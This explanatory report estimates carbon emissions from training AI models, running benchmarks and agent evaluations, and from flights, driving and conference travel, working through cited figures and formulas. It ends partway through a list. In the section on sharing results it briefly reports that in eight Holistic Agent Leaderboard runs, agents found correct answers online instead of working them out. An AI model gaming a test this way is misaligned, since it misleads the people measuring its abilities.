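OpenAI has not published the emissions of GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and outside estimates range from about 5,000 to 15,000 tonnes. Masley traces the low figure, 5,184 tonnes, to Stanford's AI Index for 2025. The high figure comes from Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen, who worked from leaked details indicating that 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs ran for 90 to 100 days. He estimated that they used 51 to 62 gigawatt-hours of electricity (a gigawatt-hour is a million kilowatt-hours), which would emit 12,456 to 14,994 tonnes at the average carbon intensity of California's grid.

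The lower estimate of 5,184 tonnes probably assumes that GPT-4 used much less electricity, as well as a lower carbon intensity. Masley attributes most of the gap to carbon intensity, but Ludvigsen's totals already imply about 0.24 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, well below the US average. To get 5,184 tonnes from the same electricity, the grid would have to emit only 0.08 to 0.10 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

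The electricity figure looks high. It averages about one kilowatt per GPU, including the rest of the server and the building, though an A100 itself draws at most 0.4 kilowatts. With Epoch AI's overheads for Grok 4, the same GPUs would have used about 40 to 44 gigawatt-hours and emitted around 10,000 tonnes.

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) also estimates 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4, using a model that fills in missing details with assumptions. The same model gave 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with published estimates of 50 to 80, because the assumed location and electricity mix were wrong. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to rule out a similar error for GPT-4.

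Both ends of the range cover only the final run. Masley multiplies Stanford's 5,184 tonnes by the median ratio of 2.2 to include development, which gives about 11,400, and suggests that manufacturing the hardware could bring the total to 14,000. A figure of 15,000 tonnes could therefore describe either a final run with high electricity use or a whole project whose final run used less. Multiplying Ludvigsen's estimate by 2.2 gives 27,000 to 33,000 tonnes.

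Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had a far larger final run. Epoch AI estimated that it took 246 million H100-hours, and calculated its electricity use and emissions in these steps:

- The GPUs would use 172 gigawatt-hours at their full power of 0.7 kilowatts.
- Multiplying by 2.03 for the other hardware and by a PUE of 1.2 gives about 420.
- Training draws about three-quarters of peak power on average, which brings the total down to roughly 310.
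- Power from natural gas, at 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, turns this into about 154,000 tonnes.

Epoch AI based its GPU-hours estimate largely on vague public statements by xAI, and warns that the estimate is very uncertain. Assuming natural gas is better supported, since xAI's data centre in Memphis seems to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time. Masley calculates that the same run would have emitted about 115,000 tonnes on the average US grid and 62,000 on California's.

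Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tonnes for Grok 4, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI's calculation includes a factor of 2.03 for other hardware. Without it, the result would be about 76,000 tonnes, so leaving out that hardware might explain most of the difference, but the close match could be a coincidence.

Applying that factor to the smaller OLMo project would raise its total from 493 to nearly 1,000 tonnes. Comparing the published totals for Grok 4 and OLMo therefore exaggerates how much more Grok 4 emitted.

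xAI's development runs would come on top. With Cottier and colleagues' ratios, 154,000 tonnes for the final run would imply 185,000 to 620,000 for the whole project, and about 340,000 at the median. These numbers only illustrate the possible scale, because xAI has not published what it spent on experiments.

### Open models in total

Hugging Face hosts about two million models and lets developers state a model's training emissions on its page. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,422 models with an entry in the emissions field and fewer than 200 that gave further details in their descriptions, less than 0.2% of the total.

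Among larger developers, Meta reported 8,930 tonnes for training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model in 2024. The French company Mistral commissioned a full life-cycle study of Mistral Large 2, which the programmer Simon Willison summarised on his blog. The study's total of 20,400 tonnes covers training and 18 months of use, so it can't be compared directly with Meta's figure. Neither figure shows how much the development runs contributed.

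Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the missing emissions. They selected 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each, and excluded copies and converted versions that had needed no new training. For most language models, they estimated the computation from this standard formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

They then converted the operations into electricity and emissions using figures for the hardware, the building's overhead, delays during the run, and the local grid. When a developer had not said where a model was trained, they inferred the location from its institution or used a world average of 0.445 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

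Wang and colleagues filled the other gaps according to what the developer had disclosed. If the page gave the hardware, GPU-hours or computation in detail, they calculated emissions from both the electricity and the computation and compared the results. If it gave only part of this, they filled in the rest with typical values from better-documented models. About half of the models had almost no usable information, so they estimated those emissions from the number of parameters or, when that was missing, used the average for similar models.

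They put the total for all models up to August 2025 at about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. A few very large runs account for much of this. By their estimate, Llama 3.1 405B alone emitted 8,176 tonnes, nearly 14% of the total, while all the models adapted from existing ones together emitted about 4,000. Annual emissions grew from about 450 tonnes in 2020–2021 to more than 40,000 in 2024–2025.

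To test the method, Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with 292 models whose developers had published emissions. After they removed outliers, the median error was 32%, and 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published value. The error was larger for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which they estimated at 1,010 tonnes, while Meta had reported 1,900.

The margin of 24,000 tonnes may be too narrow. Wang and colleagues combined the errors in computation, hardware, overhead and grid as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is appropriate if the errors are independent. But they applied the same assumptions to thousands of models, and an error in one assumption would shift all the estimates in the same direction. Developers who publish emissions may also differ from those who don't, so the 292 test cases are weaker evidence about the poorly documented half.

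The total includes only finished models. Wang and colleagues left out hyperparameter searches, ablations and repeated experiments because developers rarely disclose them, and they excluded hardware manufacturing. Multiplying the total by the ratios from OLMo (1.5) and BLOOM (2.7) would give 90,000 to 160,000 tonnes. A single closed model may have emitted more than all the finished open ones combined, since Stanford's lower estimate for Grok 4's final run is above 60,000 tonnes.

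### Repeated and buggy runs

Failed and preliminary runs can make up a much larger share of the total computing for small experiments than for large models. Developers check carefully before a large training run because a bug would be so expensive, whereas a researcher whose experiment takes an hour can fix the code and start again.

*Green Recommender Systems* (Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examines this in research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products to users. The researchers reviewed 79 papers from the field's main conference in 2013 and 2023 and rebuilt typical experiments from both years. They measured the whole computer's electricity use with a power meter at the wall socket, which includes the consumption that GPU readings miss.

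Training and testing one model on one dataset used 0.45 kilowatt-hours on average. A typical 2023 paper compared seven models on three datasets and tried 16 settings for each combination. That comes to 151 kilowatt-hours (7 × 3 × 16 × 0.45) if every run works the first time.

Wegmeth and colleagues asked practitioners and the developers of three widely used software libraries how much energy a whole paper takes compared with one clean run of its experiments. The median answer was 40 times as much, which raises the total to 6,048 kilowatt-hours, or about 2,900 kilograms of CO2e at the world average carbon intensity they used.

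The factor of 40 is the weakest part of the estimate, because it comes from a few people's recollections, which ranged from 5 to 300. A factor of 5 would put a paper's emissions at about 360 kilograms, and a factor of 300 would put them at about 22 tonnes. The factor also can't be compared directly with the ratios for language models, because the single clean run already includes the search over 16 settings, which the OLMo team would have counted as development.

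Much of this extra computing is useful. Researchers repeat experiments to check that a result wasn't due to chance, and they need prototypes and test runs to get the code working. But Wegmeth and colleagues describe waste that better habits could prevent, such as jobs that crash on an unexpected error or whole experiments repeated because of a bug. They suggest that some researchers accept this waste because rerunning a failed job takes less of their time than writing checks to prevent the failure.

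Across a field, these small experiments can together emit as much as a large project. If each of the 269 submissions to the 2023 conference had taken as much computing as the typical paper, they would have emitted about 780 tonnes in total, more than the 493 tonnes that Morrison and colleagues estimated for OLMo. With a factor of 5 instead of 40, the total would be just under 100 tonnes, so the comparison depends mainly on how often researchers reran their experiments.

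## Counting benchmarks and evaluations

Developers test a model many times before release, and outside groups keep testing it afterwards. One evaluation can emit less than a kilogram or more than a tonne, mainly because benchmarks differ in how much computation they require.

### What uses the energy

The simplest benchmarks are fixed question sets. The model answers each question, so the energy used depends on the number of questions and the length of the answers. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the GPU energy of open models on Nvidia's B200 chips. An ordinary chat reply took 184 joules on average, while a reply to a hard problem took 4,625 joules when the model reasoned at length first. The reasoning replies had ten times as many tokens, and each token also took more energy, because long texts fill the GPU's memory, so it can process fewer requests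 at once. With a PUE of 1.2 and a grid at 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, 14,000 questions would emit about 0.3 kilograms at the chat rate and 7.6 kilograms at the reasoning rate.

Agent benchmarks set a task, such as fixing a bug or finding a product on a website, and the model works through it in many steps. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to tools and sends back the results. Most of the tokens are text that the model rereads. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki, 2026) reports that input made up more than 99% of the tokens in its runs on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. Longer tasks use more energy even when they fail. In *AgentStop*, a failed coding attempt used nearly nine times as much energy as a failed web search question. Elaborate scaffolds usually increase energy use too. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026)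 compares several designs across 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the multi-agent design never used the least energy.

Some benchmarks require the researcher, or the agent being tested, to train new models to get a score. This keeps GPUs busy for hours, even if few tokens are read or written.

### Emissions from fixed question sets

Between June 2024 and January 2025, Hugging Face evaluated more than 3,000 models on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. The company's paper *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025) analyses 2,742 of them and reports that evaluating the best community-made models with fewer than 10 billion parameters emitted less than 5 kilograms of CO₂ per model. By Hugging Face's formula, an eight-GPU server emits 5 kilograms in about 3.3 hours. At 5 kilograms each, 3,000 evaluations would emit 15 tonnes, but large models emitted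 more and many small ones less.

Like the company's formula, these figures are based on full GPU power and leave out the rest of the server. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of the field, cites research that measured emissions from the whole system at up to 2.4 times those from the GPUs alone. Hugging Face also ran the tests on GPUs that were idle between other jobs. Those GPUs would have drawn some power anyway, so the tests added less to emissions than the published figures suggest.

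Larger models generally emitted more, as did models that wrote longer answers. The original version of Qwen2-72B, a Chinese open model, emitted far more than versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. Hugging Face found that the original's answers were often rambling or repetitive. The test gave no stopping signal, so the model could keep writing until it reached the length limit.

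Researchers have to estimate the emissions of commercial models from token counts. In *Sustainable LLM Benchmarking*, Lemonnier, Kluska and Morel put about 124,000 questions from six sets to two OpenAI models. They estimated emissions of 1.9 kilograms for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2 kilograms for GPT-4o mini, and extrapolated to 157 kilograms for o1, an early reasoning model.

The o1 figure is almost certainly too high. It is based on 8.85 milligrams of CO2e per output token in France. At 0.057 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the French figure used for BLOOM, 1,000 output tokens would use 155 watt-hours, about 160 times Watershed's default for a large provider. Manufacturing emissions could explain only a little of the gap. With Watershed's defaults for input and output, the same test would use about 23 kilowatt-hours and emit 8 kilograms of CO2e on a grid that emits 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

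In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) published every step of their emissions estimate. They tested ten ways of prompting four commercial models on moral questions and on requests designed to get around safety rules. They logged 96.6 million tokens and multiplied that by 1.5 to cover preliminary tuning, retries and answers their software could not read. Assuming 2.5 joules per token and a PUE of 1.15, they estimated that the resulting 145 million tokens used about 115 kilowatt-hours and emitted 40 to 52 kilograms. A plain question took an estimated 0.37 watt-hours, while a five-stage "thought experiment" took 9.97 and generally gave less accurate moral judgments.

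### Converting GPU-hours

The arithmetic is simpler for benchmarks that involve training models, because their protocols often fix the GPU-hours in advance. The Well is a collection of 16 scientific datasets, with simulations of fluids, supernovae and living systems. Training one model on one dataset takes 12 hours on a single H100. To compare a new model design fairly, a researcher trains it on all 16 datasets at five learning rates each, for a total of 80 training runs, or 960 GPU-hours.

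Ghosh, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 account for the EvalEval Coalition, put a full sweep of four designs at 3,840 H100-hours. The emissions follow in three steps:

- 3,840 GPU-hours × 0.7 kilowatts = 2,688 kilowatt-hours for the GPUs
- 2,688 × a PUE of 1.2 = 3,226 kilowatt-hours for the data centre
- 3,226 × 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour = 1,129 kilograms, or about 1.1 tonnes

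Making the hardware would add about 50 kilograms at the earlier rate of 13 grams per GPU-hour.

The same method works for three benchmarks that test whether agents can do machine-learning research. RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks. MLE-bench has 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours for each. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers. MLE-bench and PaperBench use Nvidia's A10, a smaller chip that draws at most 0.15 kilowatts.

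| One evaluation | GPU-hours | Electricity (kWh) | CO2e (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 240 (A10) | 43 | 15 |
| RE-Bench | 56–336 (H100) | 47–282 | 16–99 |
| MLE-bench | 1,800 (A10) | 324 | 113 |
| The Well, one design | 960 (H100) | 806 | 282 |
| The Well, four designs | 3,840 (H100) | 3,226 | 1,129 |

The A10 figures are probably the most incomplete, since the processors, memory and fans use a larger share of the server's power when the chip is small.

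The table also leaves out the energy used by the agent's own language model. In one MLE-bench run, OpenAI's o1-preview processed 127.5 million input tokens and generated 15 million output tokens. Using Watershed's defaults, that comes to 55 kilowatt-hours and 19 kilograms of emissions, which brings the run's total to about 130 kilograms. Ghosh and colleagues price the run at roughly $5,500, about half of it for those tokens, but the tokens account for only about 15% of the estimated emissions.

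### What a price in dollars can show

Most agent benchmarks run on commercial models, so researchers know what they were charged but not how many GPU-hours they used. The best-documented case is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. The cheapest benchmark averaged $13 per evaluation, and the most expensive, a set of web tasks called Online Mind2Web, averaged more than $450. The HAL team did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on those web tasks because it expected a bill of about $20,000. Ghosh and colleagues report that one evaluation on GAIA, whose questions require both web searches and reasoning, can cost $2,829.

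Multiplying these sums by an emissions factor would give a meaningless result, because prices don't follow energy use. Providers also have to pay for hardware, staff and research, and they set prices with competitors in mind. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far wider gap than any plausible difference in energy. Ruf and colleagues paid about six times as much per software bug with Claude Opus 4.6 ($2.91) as with GPT-5.3-codex ($0.50), but estimated that Claude used only 1.4 times as much electricity. That estimate counts only output tokens, so both models used more electricity than estimated, and the ratio might change if input tokens were included.

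The price of a run can still be used to estimate an upper limit on its emissions. Suppose the provider charges at least what it would cost to rent the GPUs, an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, as Ghosh and colleagues assume, and it always runs at full power. HAL's $40,000 would then buy at most 16,000 GPU-hours. At 0.294 kilograms per GPU-hour (0.7 × 1.2 × 0.35), the limit is 4.7 tonnes. For the GAIA run, it is about 330 kilograms. The limit is higher if GPUs rent for less, reaching 7.9 tonnes for HAL at $1.49 an hour, and it doesn't hold if the provider sells below cost.

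HAL's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. If coding agents use 50 to 250 watt-hours per million tokens, which seems reasonable, all the runs together used 125 to 625 kilowatt-hours and emitted 44 to 220 kilograms. The ceiling is therefore about 20 to 100 times too high to serve as an estimate. Even if every token had used as much energy as Watershed assumes for output tokens, the total would be 840 kilograms.

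Higher spending often did not improve scores in HAL's results. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. In *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents*, Krupp, Geißler and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in measured energy. They ran five web agents with small open models on the older Mind2Web benchmark. The agent that used the least GPU energy (0.33 kilowatt-hours) scored highest, and the one that used the most (3.31 kilowatt-hours) scored lowest. With the same PUE and grid as before, this range corresponds to 0.14 to 1.4 kilograms of emissions for the whole benchmark.

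Krupp and colleagues also estimated one agent's energy use from published information, and the result was seven times the measured value. They had the agent's code and knew which models it used, information that outsiders rarely have about commercial systems.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation ran a well-known and expensive evaluation of a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 87.5% in its most intensive setting, with 1,024 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, and 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle. The intensive setting used about 170 times as many tokens.

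In *OpenAI o3*, the blogger matejbabis estimates that the intensive setting emits 635 kilograms of CO2 per puzzle. ARC Prize had not published a price for that setting, so matejbabis multiplies the $20 price of the cheaper one by 172, the reported ratio of computing between the two, to get $3,440. Dividing that by an assumed $1.49 per GPU-hour gives 2,309 GPU-hours. At 0.74 kilowatts per GPU, including the building's overhead, this takes 1,716 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which produces 635 kilograms of CO2 at 0.37 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

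The starting price was a guess, and Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) reported that ARC Prize raised it in early 2025 from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle, after choosing a more expensive OpenAI model as its guide. ARC Prize now lists $4,560, based on another model's price. The blog post's method would convert these last two prices into 5.5 tonnes and 840 kilograms of emissions, although the computing had been done months earlier and its electricity use had not changed. For the cheaper setting, Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded a price of $6,677 for a run on 400 public puzzles, which ARC Prize now lists at $66,772.

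The running time is another reason to doubt the estimate. Each puzzle took 13.8 minutes, and using 2,309 GPU-hours in that time would require about 10,000 GPUs, or ten for each attempt. But providers normally have GPUs handle many requests together.

Token counts give a better estimate. The run used 57 million tokens per puzzle, so 635 kilograms implies 30 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens. Watershed's default of 0.96 watt-hours per 1,000 output tokens would give 55 kilowatt-hours and 20 kilograms per puzzle. Some published rates are higher. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) draws on a study that puts a long GPT-5 prompt, with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, at 33.8 watt-hours. Spreading that energy evenly over the tokens gives about 62 kilograms per puzzle. Assigning all of it to the output would give 475 kilograms, but the 1,500 tokens may leave out hidden reasoning, which would make the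 true rate lower. A range of 20 to 60 kilograms per puzzle, or 2 to 6 tonnes for all 100, seems the most defensible.

That is a lot for one test, but few evaluations are like it. OpenAI later released a different version of o3, which cost $1.22 to $2.52 per puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the higher price implies emissions of at most 0.3 kilograms per puzzle.

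### Repeats and checkpoints

All these figures cover one pass through a benchmark, which is often too little to show how reliable an agent is, because an agent may solve a task once and fail at it the next time. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when a task counts only if the agent solves it in all eight runs. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of HAL's tests only once because repeats were too expensive. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000 and, by the token estimate, emit 350 to 1,750 kilograms.

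Mistakes add to an evaluation's total emissions, just as they do during model development. The HAL team tested one τ-bench scaffold before discovering that its prompts contained examples from the benchmark, which made the results unusable. A full account of an evaluation should include such runs, though they don't show up in a published score.

Developers also test models during training by saving copies, known as checkpoints, and running benchmarks on them to see how the model's abilities develop. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia series, a total of 2,464. If each test took an hour on an eight-GPU server, testing them all would emit about 3.7 tonnes by Hugging Face's formula. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research warning that testing checkpoints can take more computing than training the model. This is most likely for small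 models, which take less computing to train but are tested on the same number of questions as large ones. Checkpoint tests count as development in a project's accounts, so an analyst who also lists them under evaluation would count them twice.

More attempts and longer reasoning also raise the total, often for little gain. HAL compared higher and lower reasoning settings in 36 cases, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. Ruf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini review its own answers to mathematics problems. Going from one call to three raised its accuracy on the easier set from 44% to 59% and multiplied emissions by 2.8. Further calls added emissions without clearly improving accuracy.

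### Using fewer questions

Fixed question sets contain a lot of redundancy. A question that nearly every model gets right, or nearly every model gets wrong, does little to rank them. HELM, a Stanford benchmark from 2022, originally took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours for each open model. At the H100's full power, 4,200 GPU-hours would emit 1.2 tonnes, which is an upper limit because the chips of 2022 drew less. Researchers later found that HELM could produce nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing, which would reduce the 1.2 tonnes to about 6 to 12 kilograms. They proposed testing every model with little computing first and using the full set only to separate the leaders. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, cuts a set of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

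Lemonnier and colleagues used random selection instead and recommended a much smaller cut. They looked for the point at which a model's running score levels off, and kept 40.7% of the questions. This changed the scores by an average of 0.75% in relative terms and reduced emissions by about 59%. But the cutoff was almost exactly 40.7% for all six question sets, whatever their size, and about 40% again when they applied the method to sets they had already shortened. This suggests that the cutoff depends more on the method than on the questions.

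Sampling theory gives a more useful guide. The standard error of a score from n randomly chosen questions is roughly:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model answers 79% of 1,370 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 1.1 percentage points. This fits the results of Lemonnier and colleagues, who cut one set from 49,947 questions to about 1,370 and found that scores typically moved by about 0.9 points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, so a small sample can separate a strong model from a weak one but not two that are nearly equal.

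Agent benchmarks can be shrunk much less. The best method that Ghosh and colleagues report keeps only tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved, which reduces the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking. Each remaining task still takes many steps, and results vary from run to run, so dropping too many tasks makes the scores mostly noise. Stopping runs that are likely to fail, as in *AgentStop*, also saves a limited amount of energy, because a coding run uses more than half of its energy in the first ten steps.

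For benchmarks that train models, Ghosh and colleagues found no general way to reduce the computation without narrowing what the benchmark measures. Dropping half the datasets in The Well would halve its emissions, but the score would no longer cover the omitted kinds of physics.

### Sharing results

A result that others can reuse saves them from running the whole evaluation again. A company may test a model, an academic group may repeat part of the test, and an auditor may run it again, often because the company published only a final score. One independent reproduction of HAL cost $46,000, slightly more than the original. Repeating an evaluation has some value as a check, but a group studying why agents fail could use the existing logs.

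Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, gives researchers a common format for such records, along with tools that convert the output of popular testing software to that format. HAL has also published its agent logs. An older shared record, NAS-Bench-101, is a benchmark for methods that search for good neural network designs. It includes a table of results from networks that took more than 100 years of processor time to train. Researchers can look up how well a design performs instead of using between one and more than 100 GPU-hours for each comparison. Such a table saves energy only if enough people use it to make up for the initial training.

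Shared results can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so scores from before and after the change are for different models. In eight of HAL's runs, agents found the correct answers online instead of working them out. Openly shared logs could make that easier unless researchers keep the solutions out of them.

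## Counting flights, driving and conference travel

Estimating a traveller's emissions is like estimating an experiment's, but with fuel in place of electricity. Flights need the most care because hundreds of people and tonnes of cargo share one aircraft, and because carbon dioxide causes only part of its warming effect.

### A passenger's share of a flight

The British government publishes emissions factors every year for companies that report their business travel. The UK government's *2026 Government greenhouse gas conversion factors for company reporting* (2026) explains how to get from an aircraft's fuel to one passenger's share. In simplified form:

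CO2 per passenger-kilometre = E × F × C / (S × L)

E is the CO2 the aircraft emits per kilometre, S is the number of seats and L is the share of seats filled. F is the share of emissions attributed to passengers rather than cargo, and C adjusts for cabin class.

A Boeing 787-9 on a long-haul route emits 18.8 kilograms per kilometre. It has 273 seats, 82% of them full, so each passenger's share starts at 84 grams per kilometre. Passengers account for about 83% of the total on long-haul flights, which lowers the share to 70 grams. An economy seat takes up less room than the average seat, so its share is 77% of the average, or 53 grams.

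Emissions per passenger depend heavily on the aircraft. An Airbus A380 emits a third more per passenger than the 787-9 before the adjustments for freight and cabin. Across all long-haul flights by UK airlines, the economy figure is 63 grams.

Assigning all of an aircraft's emissions to passengers, and none to freight, would raise the long-haul average from 82.5 to 99.6 grams but hardly change the short-haul average.

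The adjustment for seat class is rough. The UK government counts a business seat as 2.9 economy seats and a first-class seat as 4, based largely on a 2008 review of 16 airlines. The government notes that there is no agreed method, and that a first-class seat can take up from three to more than six times the space of a basic economy seat.

The last step is to multiply by the distance. Aircraft rarely fly the shortest path and sometimes circle before landing, so the method adds 8% to the direct distance between the airports.

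### Contrails and one long-haul trip

Aircraft also warm the climate by leaving contrails, which are ice clouds, and by emitting nitrogen oxides, which change the amounts of ozone and methane in the air. The UK government recommends multiplying a flight's CO2 by 1.7 to allow for these effects, but publishes its emission factors with and without the multiplier.

The table applies both choices to a return trip from London to Los Angeles, 8,900 kilometres each way.

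| Cabin | Fuel burned only (tonnes CO2e) | With non-CO2 effects (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Premium economy | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Business | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| First | 4.9 | 8.3 |

The economy passenger's emissions are 17,800 kilometres × 1.08 × 63.7 grams without the other effects. Including them raises the 63.7 grams to 107.9. The same steps give 0.152 kilograms per kilometre for the average long-haul passenger, close to the 0.15282 in Climatiq's *International long-haul flight* (2026), a commercial copy of the official factor.

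The multiplier of 1.7 is uncertain, partly because scientists don't know how much contrails warm the planet. A 2021 assessment led by the atmospheric scientist David Lee, which the British method relies on, estimated that their effect in 2018 was between half and nearly three times that of the CO2 that aviation had added to the air. The multiplier also depends on the time horizon chosen. Contrails vanish within hours, while much of the CO2 stays for centuries, so contrails cause a larger share of the warming over a short period. The multiplier is 4.0 over 20 years, 2.3 over 50 and 1.7 over 100. A measure based only on the temperature a century from now gives 1.1.

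For a comparison with computing, 1.7 is the natural choice because emissions figures for electricity normally use the 100-year horizon too. A 20-year horizon would give 4.9 tonnes for the economy trip, but it would also require recalculating power station emissions, because methane leaking from gas supplies counts for more over 20 years.

None of these figures covers extracting and refining the fuel, which the British factors list separately, or building the aircraft and airports.

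### Driving and other optional activities

Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of CO2, so a car that uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres emits 0.16 kilograms per kilometre. Cars use more fuel on the road than in laboratory tests, so the UK government adds 23% to the test results of cars from 2025 and 41.5% to those of cars from 2015. A larger or older car can easily emit 0.24 kilograms per kilometre, the rate implied by a commuting estimate in Kapoor, Ružičková and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying the carbon footprint of conference travel*.

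An electric car uses roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre. Official British figures for trams imply a grid intensity of about 0.167 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so the car would emit 0.033 kilograms per kilometre in Britain. It would emit 0.07 on a grid with an intensity of 0.35, and 0.12 in Poland. These figures go out of date quickly. Bert, Bahou and Robertson (2026) report in *2026 Government Greenhouse Gas Conversion Factors For Company Reporting* that the British electricity factor fell by 26% in one update. About a quarter of that fall came from changes in method rather than cleaner power.

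These car figures are for the whole vehicle, so two people sharing a car each account for half. The flight figures are per passenger.

The table converts some optional activities into GPU-hours at 0.24 kilograms each, the rate for the Virginia server in the earlier example.

| Activity | CO2e (kg) | Equivalent GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km in a petrol car | 16 | 67 |
| 100 km in an electric car, Britain | 3.3 | 14 |
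| 100 km by coach, one passenger | 3.9 | 16 |
| One night in a three-star hotel | 10–20 | 42–83 |
| A day's food, with meat | 5.6 | 23 |
| A day's food, plant-based | 2.9 | 12 |
| Eight hours of a one-kilowatt air conditioner | 2.8 | 12 |
| One hour on a video call | 0.15–0.25 | 0.6–1 |
| One hour of streaming, television only | 0.035 | 0.15 |

The coach figure comes from the UK government, and the hotel, food and video-call figures come from Kapoor, Ružičková and colleagues. The figures for the air conditioner and a 100-watt television assume a grid that emits 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

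Kapoor, Ružičková and colleagues present the food values as emissions per meal, but their total of 14 to 28 kilograms for a five-day conference works only if each value covers a whole day. Emissions would be above the meat average on a day that included beef and below it on a day with chicken. The video-call figure is probably too high. On a grid at 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, it implies that each participant used 0.4 to 0.7 kilowatt-hours an hour, many times what a laptop uses. The streaming figure is too low because it leaves out the network and the data centre.

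At these rates, running an eight-GPU server for a day (46 kilograms) emits about as much as driving a petrol car 290 kilometres. The economy trip to Los Angeles emits as much as driving about 13,000 kilometres, more than many people drive in a year.

### Ten magnetic-resonance conferences

The most detailed recent comparison of conference travel with research itself comes from outside AI. Kapoor, Ružičková and colleagues at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) examined ten conferences, held from 2016 to 2025, on nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique for studying molecules with powerful magnets. Seven were editions of the European meeting EUROMAR, held in cities including Aarhus and Bilbao, and the other three took place in Boston, Seoul and Asilomar, California. Attendance ranged from about 470 to 1,100.

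The researchers collected lists of participants from organisers, conference apps and books of abstracts, and assumed that everyone had travelled from the city of their institution. For the European meetings, they assumed that people took the train for journeys of up to 400 kilometres each way and flew for longer ones, then repeated the calculation with a limit of 800 kilometres. For the meetings elsewhere, they assumed that people drove short distances and flew the rest. They used a tool called Carbontracer to calculate the emissions from each route, and added an allowance for building and maintaining railways and airports.

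A EUROMAR meeting caused 700 to 900 tonnes of travel emissions, or 1.2 to 1.3 tonnes per participant. With the longer limit for train trips, the average fell to about 1 tonne. The average for meetings outside Europe was two to three times as high. A third of the participants in Seoul came from South Korea, and excluding them raised the average for that meeting to more than 3.1 tonnes.

Someone who flew from Europe to an overseas conference emitted 4 to 5 tonnes by this method. Hotels, food and the venue added only tens of kilograms.

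No one checked these journeys against actual tickets. The team assumed direct flights, and estimates that connections make the true emissions from flying about 20% higher. But the conversion factors are fairly high. According to an appendix to the preprint by Kapoor, Ružičková and colleagues, Carbontracer counts the construction and maintenance of the aircraft and doubles a flight's CO2 to cover effects at altitude, whereas the British method multiplies it by 1.7. The team then added 15% of the direct emissions for airports. With the same multipliers, the British average for all cabins would put the Los Angeles trip at 3.4 tonnes, so Carbontracer's basic figure per kilometre must be higher as well. For an economy passenger from western Europe, 2 to 3 tonnes seems a better estimate for a conference in California. The study also gives 4.5 tonnes for a typical return trip across the Atlantic,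 but by the British factors, an economy passenger flying from London to New York and back emits only about 1.3 tonnes.

The comparison with laboratory work has attracted the most interest. According to Kapoor, Ružičková and colleagues, a European who travels to the California meeting emits more than half a year of making samples, running NMR machines and computing combined. They put the three activities at these annual amounts per person:

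- 2.5 to 7 tonnes for chemicals and other consumables
- 0.8 to 5 tonnes for the NMR machines, depending on the country's electricity
- 1.4 tonnes for computing, an average over all of ISTA's employees

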